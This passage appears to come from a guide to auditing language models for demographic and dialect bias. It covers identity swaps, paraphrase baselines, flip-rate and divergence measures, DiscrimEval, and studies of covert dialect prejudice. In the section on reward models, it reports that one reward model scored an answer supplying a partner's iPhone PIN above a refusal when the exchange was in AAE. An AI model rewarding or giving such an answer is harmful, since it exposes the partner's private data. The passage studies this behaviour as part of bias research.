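where FPR is the rate of such mistakes and the bar marks its average over the six groups. If a model made the mistake on 20 per cent of sentences about White people and on 12 per cent for the average group, the gap for White people would be 8 points.

On the set of templates that included the "heritage" sentence, most of the models made this mistake more often about White people than about other groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this shows bias against White people. American writers tend to mention a person's race only when the person isn't White, so "president" is contrasted with "Black president" much more often than with "White president". Linguists call this *markedness*. A model may misjudge "White president" because the phrase is rare in its training data.

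This is still a hypothesis. Testing it properly would probably mean training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race as consistently for one group as for any other, which would be very expensive. Some of the templates also have a simpler problem. "A splendid show of White heritage" sounds like praise for a white-nationalist march, so a model that calls it negative may be reading it as many people would. Swapping the race in that sentence also changes its connotations, as it does with "black power" and "white power". But this doesn't explain the results for templates like "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", where every model was less likely to mistake the White version for a positive sentence.

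Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that mentions no race. Suppose a model scores "a CEO" at 70, "a White CEO" at 60 and "a Black CEO" at 62 (these numbers are invented). Comparing only the White and Black versions shows a 2-point gap against White people. Adding the version without race shows that mentioning either race lowers the score by 8 to 10 points, a larger effect. The added version isn't a perfect control, because "a CEO" doesn't simply mean a White CEO, and the tester needs to know which group is the default in the training text.

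The distortion may be shrinking. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared the highest and lowest group gaps for wrongly negative answers. The average difference between them was 20.7 points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 for the newer Llama-3-8B, though both models are now old.

A template's wording can affect the result, as can its race terms. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) tested whether bias scores stayed the same when researchers reworded earlier templates without changing their meaning, and concluded that measuring bias with templates is unreliable.

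### What else a name changes

A first name can suggest a person's age, class and region as well as race and gender. Aaliyah became popular in the United States in the 1990s, so a 59-year-old Aaliyah is unusual. Parents' choice of names also varies by class and region.

Young and Matthews tried to separate the effect of a name from the effect of gender. They gave five models descriptions of emergency patients and asked how urgently each patient needed care, on a scale from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The medical details came from a Boston hospital's records, which contained no names, so the researchers added first names typical of each patient's gender and race. In the main test, they changed the gender word, the pronouns and the name together. For two of the models, they then made the changes separately.

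| What changed | Gemini 3 Flash, level changed | DeepSeek-V3.1, level changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 11.0% |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 9.9% |

The third row includes swaps like Keisha for Aaliyah, both typical names for Black women. A tester who thinks of a name as a label for gender and race would expect no change from these swaps. On these figures, changing the name within a group matters nearly as much as changing the gender.

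But both columns have problems. Changing the name and gender together affected Gemini *less* than changing either one alone, which is strange. Young and Matthews ran the separate changes through a different online service from the main test and collected new answers only for the edited texts. They therefore seem to have compared one service's answers to the edited texts with the other's answers to the originals, so some of the differences may come from the change of service.

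DeepSeek has no such problem, but its answers vary a lot anyway. In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both texts and made the pronouns neutral. That should leave two identical texts, yet DeepSeek gave different urgency levels to 11.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with 12.0 per cent under the full swap. Most of DeepSeek's changes under any of the swaps may therefore be noise, and the 9.9 per cent for names is weak evidence that names affect its answers.

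The *direction* of DeepSeek's changes is much better evidence of bias. In the full swap, the model gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man (about 765 pairs against 355). Among patients with chest pain, the counts were 91 against 10. With the name, age and gender removed, the ratio was 1.00. The total number of changes was almost the same in both conditions, so looking only at that total would have missed a bias against women.

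A tester who uses names should pick many for each group and report how much scores vary within each group. Suppose ten names typical of Black women get scores from 60 to 70, and ten names typical of White women get scores from 61 to 71. A study that used only one name from each list could find White women scoring 11 points higher or Black women scoring 9 points higher.

### Every edit is a compound treatment

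Even changing "male" to "female" changes more than gender. The two words differ in how often they occur in the training text and in the words that appear near them, and the swap may also change how the model processes the surrounding words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore call every such edit a *compound treatment*, a term from epidemiology for a single treatment that combines several.

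A tester can also change a patient's gender in several ways, such as by editing the first line, the pronouns or the name. We can speak of the effect of gender only if all these edits give the same result, a condition that causal researchers call treatment variation irrelevance. The tester therefore needs more evidence before attributing the effect of one edit to gender.

One option is to define the edit so precisely that there is only one way to make it, which is hard in ordinary language. Another is to try many versions of the edit and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead ask how much the answers would have changed after an edit unrelated to gender.

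Their procedure has four steps.

1. Swap the identity terms and measure what share of the text's tokens changed.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens but keeping the meaning.
3. Run the model on the original, the swapped copy and the paraphrase.
4. Test whether the swap changed the answers more than the paraphrase did.

In one of their examples, a 28-year-old woman writes that she gets a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms when she sneezes. The gender swap and the paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly", each change one of the 58 tokens in her message.

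The paraphrase has to change as much text as the swap does, because larger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether patients could look after themselves at home. The model changed its answer for about 6 per cent of patients when paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the tokens, and for 14 per cent when they changed 60 per cent. Comparing a one-word swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless.

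### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes. It counts a small shift in confidence that changes the answer the same as a large one, and it misses any shift that leaves the answer the same.

To catch those changes, a tester needs the probabilities behind the answer. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original text, $Q$ its probabilities for the edited text, and $M$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

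$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It needs a fixed set of answers and access to the probabilities, so it doesn't suit open-ended answers or closed models such as Claude.

Neither measure shows which group gained. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on log-odds. If a model says yes with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50 per cent and positive above it. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds for the swapped copy of text $i$ minus the log-odds for its paraphrase. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the swap made the person female and $-1$ if it made the person male. Then

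$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the swap's direction doesn't explain. If $\beta$ is negative, the model is less likely to say yes about women.

The measures can rank the same changes differently, as these two invented cases show.

| Probability of yes | Flip? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

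To test a divergence, Yang and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's score from the swap's score for each text and ask whether the average is above zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\text{JSD}_i(\text{swap}) - \text{JSD}_i(\text{paraphrase})\right] > 0.$$

A paired $t$-test gives the probability of an average at least this large if the swap had no extra effect. For the flip rate, they use a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw random samples of the same size from the texts, with repeats allowed, and check how often the swap's excess disappears. They also use three other measures, one closely related to JSD and two based on how well the paired answers agree.

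A test like this might be too strict to detect any effect, so it was tried on a case with an obvious answer. Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether the patient was male. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer for 87 per cent of patients, compared with 3 per cent for a paraphrase.

### Doctors, patients and professors

The baseline changes the conclusion on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Yang and colleagues chose 919 patient descriptions for which gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. A small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of them when the patient's gender changed, and on 14.1 per cent when a paraphrase altered one sentence. The difference, about seven patients, is well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.27$). Without the paraphrase baseline, the 14.9 per cent would look like serious gender bias.

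A larger model from the same family gave a different result. It changed its answer for 7.4 per cent of patients (about 68) after a gender swap and 6.0 per cent (about 55) after a paraphrase. The difference is small but statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). Although far fewer of its answers changed, the larger model showed some sensitivity to gender beyond its sensitivity to wording.

Yang and colleagues also revisited MedPerturb, a medical benchmark on which gender and writing style had reportedly affected language models more than human experts. Two Llama models read 100 patient descriptions and decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, and needed resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swapped gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or added expressive language such as "really" and exclamations. Combining the two models, three questions,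 four edits and five measures gave 120 tests.

Only 5 of the 120 showed a larger effect than the paraphrases. All five were for expressive language on the smaller model, and none involved gender. Their effects may be slightly inflated, because the expressive versions were sometimes too long for the paraphrasing model to match.

The baseline also has to be more than a repeat of the same prompt. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with the model's own random variation, 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit had a detectable effect. Two of these were gender swaps on the larger model. But 12 of the 14, including both gender swaps, were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. (The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.)

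The same method can find a bias that barely shows in the flip rate. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Compared with a paraphrase, making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and making the person male raised them by as much. If the model gave "professor" a 50 per cent probability for the paraphrase of a man's biography, the female version would lower that to about 38 per cent.

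But the model's log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of 0.5 left the answer unchanged. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies. That would hardly affect a website that used the answers as labels. The shift in scores might still matter to a recruiter who ranked candidates by them, since a small shift in the same direction for every woman could change who came first.

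### DiscrimEval and its second reading

Yang and colleagues also applied their baseline to DiscrimEval, a benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues built in 2023 from decisions someone might ask a model to make. Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to generate 96 topics, such as job offers, loans and visas, and a question about each. They kept 70 questions and made sure "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts.

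A group's *discrimination score* is the average difference, across prompts, between the model's log-odds of "yes" for that group and for the reference profile, a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50 per cent chance of a "yes", a group with a score of $+1$ would have a 73 per cent chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races over this man, and it was less favourable to people over 60. To check whether the pattern depended on the style of the questions, Tamkin and colleagues rewrote them as bulleted lists, in emotional language and with typing errors. The size of the effect changed, but its direction mostly didn't. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of the effect. They left open whether a developer should remove a preference for disadvantaged groups, since people disagree about affirmative action.

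In 2026 Yang and colleagues ran the same 70 questions on two Llama 3.1 models. The raw effects looked similar to Claude's. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds by 1.00 on average. But when they compared 14 changes of age, race or gender with matched paraphrases, none of the changes had a significantly larger effect.

The "0 of 14" result is weaker evidence against the original finding than it appears. Yang and colleagues point out that they tested different models, so they haven't contradicted the result for Claude. The measures are also a problem, because all five ignore the direction of a difference, while the discrimination score is an average in which increases and decreases cancel out.

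Suppose a model starts at even odds on four questions. Describing the applicant as Black raises the log-odds by 1 on all four. A paraphrase raises them by 1 on two questions and lowers them by 1 on the other two. The average *size* of the change is 1 in both cases, so a test that ignores direction finds no difference. But the average signed change is $+1$ for race, because the model favours Black applicants on every question, and 0 for the paraphrase, because the increases and decreases cancel.

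Yang and colleagues didn't use their regression here because it was designed for swaps in two opposite directions, and these comparisons all started from one reference profile. A tester could still subtract the paraphrase's change in log-odds from the swap's on each question and test whether the average differs from zero. This would test whether mentioning race pushed the Llama models' answers in one direction more consistently than a paraphrase did. So far we know only that it didn't disturb the answers detectably more.

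### A baseline for newer models

The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and newer models may change their decisions less often. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer versions have since replaced. The models made decisions in ten fields, such as lending and criminal sentencing. Swapping names or other signs of identity, for example changing James Smith to Jamal Washington, changed 2.2 per cent of the decisions on average.

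As a baseline, Basu and Chakraborty made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5 per cent of the decisions on these pairs changed. They conclude that developers' efforts against demographic bias have largely worked.

That may be right, but the baseline is too rough to establish it. The control edits weren't matched to the name swaps, and the same 5 per cent threshold applied to every model. A model that never changed a decision over a synonym but changed 4 per cent of its decisions over a name would pass. Oddly, names also had less effect than punctuation and synonyms, perhaps because the control pairs involved closer decisions. Each model saw only about 100 demographic pairs, so although Claude Opus 4.6 changed none of its decisions, its true rate could still be around 3 per cent.

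Basu and Chakraborty also describe a stricter check, which compares each swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length. A case counts as a win if the swap changes the decision and at least one of the random substitutions doesn't. They treat a win rate above 55 per cent as a sign of systematic bias. But every win requires a changed decision, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. A model that rejected half of all applicants solely because of their names would pass, because its win rate could be at most 50 per cent.

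### How much difference to tolerate

Before they saw any results, Young and Matthews decided to attribute a flip rate below 5 per cent to random variation and to treat one above 15 per cent as systematic bias. Deciding in advance stopped them from choosing thresholds to suit the findings, but no single set of thresholds could have fitted all five models. When they removed the name, age and gender, Gemini changed its answer on 0.5 per cent of the pairs and Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA model, on 63.5 per cent. A 4 per cent flip rate would therefore be remarkable for Gemini even though it is below the lower threshold, and a 40 per cent rate would be unremarkable for Nemotron even though it is above the upper one.

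So a tester should measure each model's noise before setting its threshold. The tester also has to say how much *extra* difference would be acceptable, which can't be determined from the noise. In the MedQA result, for example, the small model's gender swaps flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than its paraphrases did. A rough calculation from the reported $p$-value gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points fewer to 3 points more. That could satisfy a hospital willing to accept 5 extra changes per 100 patients, but not one that would accept only 1, because the data don't rule out 3.

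Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove equal treatment. To support a claim of equal treatment, the tester has to first choose a limit on the difference and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With 70 questions or 100 patients, the interval will often be too wide.

Paraphrases can also cause a null result. "Fairly intense" may not mean the same to a doctor as "somewhat intense", and if the paraphrases change the medical facts, they should change some answers. That makes the baseline too high, so a real effect of gender has to be larger to be detected. In MedPerturb, some questions also left little room for the answers to change. The smaller model classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources such as tests, so its flip rate was bound to be close to zero.

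### What the patient could complain about

Suppose a woman describes her symptoms to the small MedQA model and gets the wrong diagnosis, but would have gotten the right one if her message had said she was a man. Her gender made a difference in her case. The developer may be right to reply that replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" would also have changed the diagnosis, but that doesn't help her much, and it means the model's advice depends on her choice of adverb as well as her gender.

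The developer's reply does answer a different complaint, that the model is especially sensitive to gender. A developer could adopt either of two norms, or both:

- **Against group-specific effects.** Changing a person's group should not affect the answer more than a harmless rewording does, or push answers consistently in one group's favour.
- **Against arbitrary effects.** Nothing irrelevant to the decision, including a harmless rewording, should change the answer more than some agreed amount.

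The paraphrase baseline helps test whether the model meets the norm against group-specific effects. Someone who cares about arbitrary effects would conclude from the 14.1 per cent for paraphrases that the model isn't fit to diagnose anyone.

A model can satisfy one norm and violate the other. Here are three invented models, with 5 per cent as the limit for arbitrary effects.

| Model | Flips after a gender swap | Flips after a paraphrase | Who loses in the gender swaps | Group-specific | Arbitrary |
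|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | Women and men equally | Passes | Passes |
| B | 15% | 14% | Women and men equally | Passes | Fails |
| C | 4% | 1% | Almost always women | Fails | Passes |

There is a good case for calling only Model C discriminatory. Model B is unreliable, but equally so for women and men, and a woman it harms has the same complaint as a man it harms. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, losing out because of an adverb would be like losing out because of freckles, which is irrational but not discriminatory.

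Still, people have a reason to object to arbitrary decisions even when no group suffers more. The objection is stronger when many institutions use the same model, a problem for which Tamkin and colleagues cite work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. If one employer has an odd dislike of some phrase in a résumé, the applicant can try elsewhere. If every employer uses the same model, that phrase may shut the applicant out everywhere.

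Using only the paraphrase baseline would also reward instability. The small MedQA model passed with about 137 changed diagnoses, and the larger one failed with about 68. A developer could help the larger model pass by making it *more* sensitive to paraphrases, which would be worse for every patient. A limit on arbitrary effects would prevent this.

The two faults also need different fixes. For Model B, the developer could run several paraphrases of each message and combine the answers, or send the case to a doctor when the answers disagree. That would do little for Model C, because its answers already agree across paraphrases almost every time, and the answer they agree on is worse for women.

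## Check for bias triggered by dialect

A model can ignore every name and group label in a text and still rate people lower for how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by comparing African American English (AAE) with Standardized American English (SAE), the variety that schools and employers usually expect. AAE is a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many descendants of enslaved African Americans speak. Not all Black Americans speak it, but readers often take it as a sign that a writer is Black, as they do a first name like Lakisha.

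### Two versions of a tweet

In a "matched guise" experiment, people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models and called it matched guise probing. One of their AAE texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. The prompts never mentioned race.

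Let $a_i$ be an AAE text, $s_i$ its SAE version, and $P(x \mid t)$ the probability of the adjective $x$ after a prompt that contains the text $t$. Over $n$ pairs, the adjective's score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}.$$

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3 per cent after every AAE text and 0.2 per cent after every SAE text (invented figures), its score would be log 1.5, or about 0.41.

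The pairs came from 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had translated into SAE. Hofmann and colleagues also used unpaired tweets, since two real job applicants rarely write the same thing. The two sets gave similar results, so the researchers combined them. They tested 12 versions of five models, all now old: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Praise for the group, insults for the dialect

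The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. The five that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among people's top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings of how favourable each word is, and found that the models' words for AAE speakers were more negative than people's words for African Americans in any of the studies.

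The same models gave much more favorable answers when the prompt mentioned Black people directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", in response to the group's name, and only negative ones, such as "lazy", in response to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues call stereotypes triggered by the name overt and those triggered by the dialect covert.

To see whether training on human feedback had caused this split, they compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. The figures show how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

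| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. The comparison covers a single pair of models, so other differences between them may have contributed. Model size had a similar effect. Larger models processed AAE better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. A developer who tested only for overt prejudice would have seen steady improvement.

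Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match people to jobs. The models were less likely to match AAE speakers with any job. They linked AAE speakers most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and most weakly to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist.

The researchers used the same tweets as defendants' statements in two imaginary trials, with no other evidence. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used AAE and 62.1 per cent of those who used SAE. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of the AAE cases and 22.8 per cent of the SAE cases. The rates mean little on their own, because the researchers had adjusted for each model's initial leaning towards one outcome. The gaps between dialects are more informative, since a tweet about bad dreams is no evidence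 of a crime in either dialect. But they don't show how much dialect would matter in a trial with real evidence.

Hofmann and colleagues used texts with random errors and texts in Appalachian English to test whether the models were biased against any unusual text. Neither a general bias against errors nor one against dialects could adequately explain the results.

### What newer models do

In early 2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. When the text was in AAE, all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points, and less likely to call the writer educated, by 68.8 points.

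In a name test, the same 19 models all rated people with Black names as *more* hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points. An employer who ran only this test would conclude that Black applicants had a slight advantage. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained against the hiring bias that auditors can most easily see. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The two gaps came from different texts, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. Törnberg also built the AAE versions from a list of the dialect's features. If those versions contained more features than a speaker would normally use, that may have inflated the gap, because Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more AAE features.

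The pattern also appears in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German versions. They showed ten models one dialect writer and one standard German writer and asked, for example, which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. A score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype, and −1 means it always did the opposite. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on choices about education, so it followed the stereotype about 19 times out of 20.

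That score probably overstates the strength of the preference. The model had to give each writer a different job, so even a slight leaning could decide nearly every case. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was generally larger when the models saw both versions together than when they saw them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Recruiters who ask a model to rank candidates are asking for this kind of side-by-side comparison.

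Both teams report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and contrast this with the kinder overt stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found. The results don't conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the two later teams named a dialect. Training a model to speak well of Black people need not change how it treats someone who "writes in Alemannic German dialect".

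It is less clear how much of the effect is specific to dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) gave ten open models 260 sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked about the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. AAE and Pidgin both raised the probability of negative adjectives, but the effects were only modestly larger than those of a trivial change, such as replacing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue".

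Some effects also cancelled out. Pidgin made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. Other results are harder to explain as confusion. For example, "foreign" became more than twice as likely when the models judged a Pidgin speaker as a neighbour. AAE and Pidgin were also the hardest varieties for the models to predict, and Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between that difficulty and negative adjectives. But a correlation across only four varieties can't show that one caused the other.

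Models from 2025 and early 2026 judge people who write in dialect more harshly in tests that force a choice or a rating. None of these later studies repeated the trials. We also know much less about how dialect affects a model's decisions when it has a full file of relevant facts.

### Reward models

If newer models still have this bias, their training might be part of the cause. Developers often use a reward model to score a language model's possible answers and steer it towards the higher-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. When the prompts and answers were translated into AAE by rule, the reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in SAE, but in AAE it gave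 the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also tended to score the SAE version of an answer above the AAE version. On tweets that people had written and translated, however, nine models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the SAE versions higher, and two showed no clear preference. The results may differ because the rule-based translations of the answers sounded unnatural, or because the tweets were too unlike the answers that reward models usually score.

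*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten newer reward models by changing the dialect of a reasoning problem while keeping the correct answer the same. The differences were small, and on average the reward models favoured SAE for algorithms but AAE for logic and planning. Reward models therefore seem likely to be less accurate with AAE, but it is not established that they consistently prefer SAE. Yang also found that language models still solve fewer problems when the question is in AAE, with a gap in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5's.

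It isn't obvious what a reward model should prefer, either. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE, so some users may want an SAE reply to an AAE question. Changing a user's own AAE to SAE is different, because Black users in research cited by *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose for themselves when a model used AAE. The paper gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five preferred to continue it with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room".

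### Why swapping identity terms misses this

The tweet about bad dreams contains no identity term, so a word-swapping program can't produce a copy to compare it with. A classifier could give a worse score to every AAE text that lacks a listed identity term and still satisfy Garg and colleagues' definition perfectly.

Adding an identity term wouldn't help detect dialect bias. Suppose a classifier gives harmless comments a toxicity score of 0.2 in SAE and 0.6 in AAE (invented figures). A harmless AAE comment about gay people and its copy about straight people would both score 0.6, because both are in AAE. The gap between them would be zero, as it was for the essay scorer that ignored the writer's group but penalised a dialect. In the MedPerturb tests, too, only changes of style affected a model more than a paraphrase did.

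Someone who favours swap tests can reply that the list of terms is at fault, and that comparing texts is still the right method. Hofmann and colleagues found the bias by comparing two versions of a text. Kondapally and colleagues apply Garg and colleagues' measure directly to AAE and SAE versions of a tweet, and treat any difference in scores as a breach of counterfactual fairness. The formula doesn't require the copies to come from a word list. If the copies included an SAE translation of the text, the classifier above would have a gap of 0.4.

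Invariance across such a pair is a reasonable demand only if the translation leaves everything else that matters unchanged.

### What a translation changes

Replacing "gay" with "straight" changes one word in a sentence, but translating a sentence into another dialect can change half the words and may also change the meaning. In AAE, "he be working" means that he works regularly, so it would be wrong to translate it as "he is working", which describes what he is doing now.

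Back-translation offers a partial check. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. Let $y_A$, $y_S$ and $y_B$ be the labels (positive, negative or neutral) that a model gives to the original, the SAE version and the back-translation. The paper's measure is

$$P(y_A = y_S \mid y_A = y_B).$$

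This is the share of tweets whose label also stays the same in SAE, counting only those whose label was unchanged after the round trip. The researchers also limited it to back-translations that AAE speakers had judged natural. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.866, so about 13 per cent of these labels changed in SAE. But the check can miss changes that translation introduces into the SAE version. If the translator softened an angry tweet in SAE and restored the anger in AAE, the tweet would pass, and a different label for the SAE version would be correct.

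Swapping dialects can also change the register, or how formal a text is. "Imma stay in my room" is more casual than "I'm going to stay in my room," so a model that treats them differently may be responding to formality. "I'm gonna stay in my room" would be a closer match. The same problem may help explain why Abdullah and Orji's models linked Nigerian Standard English with fewer negative adjectives than SAE. The Nigerian versions had formal, near-standard spelling, while the SAE versions were rewritten tweets.

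Translating a text into another dialect changes what it suggests about the speaker, and the test depends on that change. Dialect can suggest race, region, class and age at once, and even spelling may suggest some of these. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and language models rated differently spelled tweets for formality, carefulness and age. A constructivist might add that speaking African American English is part of what being Black means in some communities, and Sen and Wasow's approach would treat it as one element of race. A dialect pair can therefore show that a model responds to the way someone writes, but not which of these associations caused the response.

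With that limit, a dialect change can count as a swap. Like changing a name, it is a compound treatment, but a larger one, so the tester needs more controls: an informal SAE version, a paraphrase that changes the text about as much, and a text in another dialect.

### Who decides that two texts match

Researchers have used different translators and different judges.

| Study | Translation | Check |
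|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and Orji | A language model, into the Nigerian varieties | Two native speakers of Nigerian English |
| Bui and colleagues | GPT-4o, into standard German | A native speaker of German |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Gemini 3 Flash, into SAE and back | Three native AAE speakers, on 2,000 examples |
| Mire and colleagues | Rules for grammar and spelling, into AAE | AAE speakers, in earlier work on the rules |

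A native speaker of German may not know Alemannic well enough to notice a lost nuance. In 91.3 per cent of the examples, the three AAE speakers agreed on whether the meaning matched, which is reassuring, but three people can't represent a dialect with more than 30 million speakers.

Yang measured similarity with a text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The AAE tweets and their SAE versions had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, which rules out gross mistranslation. But SAE texts with some letters swapped scored 0.956, so we can't tell from a score of 0.92 whether the tone changed.

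Mire and colleagues took their grammar rules from *VALUE* (2022), which asked AAE speakers to judge its translated sentences. The speakers disagreed most about what would be socially acceptable to say in a given setting, and less about grammar. A sentence that suits a chat with friends might seem odd in a cover letter, where many AAE speakers would switch to SAE. A tester who translates a cover letter into AAE may therefore produce a text that few applicants would send.

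Who should judge a dialect swap depends on what is being checked. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) describes a study that accepted a phrase as AAE if at least four out of five online participants agreed, whatever their background. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the public associates a phrase with AAE, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago which race a name suggested. But it is a poor test of whether a translation is authentic, since outsiders may recognise only a caricature. People who speak both varieties should judge meaning and tone.

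### When dialect is relevant

Even when a text is translated perfectly into another dialect, a different answer might be appropriate, because dialect carries information about the speaker. Whether a model should use that information depends on the task.

If the task is to guess where someone comes from, a model's answer should change with dialect. A text in Bavarian is good evidence that its writer has ties to Bavaria or Austria, and a model that gave the same guess for the standard German version would be ignoring a useful clue. African American English is weaker evidence of region, because speakers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles share many of its features. "Foreign" may even be a reasonable guess about a Pidgin speaker in Toronto, but it would be wrong to use that guess as a reason to reject the person as a neighbour.

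The job-matching results are harder to interpret. When a model is asked what job a speaker probably has, some of the difference between dialects could reflect who holds which jobs now, much as in Wang and colleagues' descriptive questions. But those statistics are a weak justification for a difference in whom the model would hire, because relying on them would help keep the same people out of those jobs.

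Judging character is a much clearer case. "I be so happy" and "I am so happy" give the same evidence about whether someone is lazy or dishonest, which is almost none. Even if a model could use a statistical link between dialect and schooling to estimate education, education isn't character, and a defendant's grammar has no bearing on whether he committed a crime. Both versions should therefore get the same verdicts, criminal sentences and honesty ratings.

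Formal prose needs more than one label. If a teacher has asked for SAE, a model that grades the essays can deduct points for "ain't" as a departure from the assignment, but it should score the argument the same in either dialect. (Some educators think schools shouldn't require SAE, and they would reject even that deduction.) Similarly, a model that answers no to Törnberg's question about professional tone may be describing what many employers expect, but that doesn't justify calling the writer less intelligent, as 16 of the 19 models tended to do.

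For hiring, the answer depends on the job. An employer who needs someone to write press releases in SAE has a reason to consider how well applicants write it, although a casual message in AAE wouldn't show that an applicant can't write SAE. For a warehouse job, the same requirement would turn away AAE speakers over a skill the work doesn't need, much as the height rule turned away women.

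## Check topics, framing and open-ended answers

A tester can usually translate a text from AAE into SAE, if imperfectly, but some texts have no counterpart because their subject mostly concerns one group. Suppose a user writes, "I'm a woman and I gave birth six weeks ago. When can I start running again?" Changing "woman" to "man" produces nonsense, and there is no equivalent question about men.

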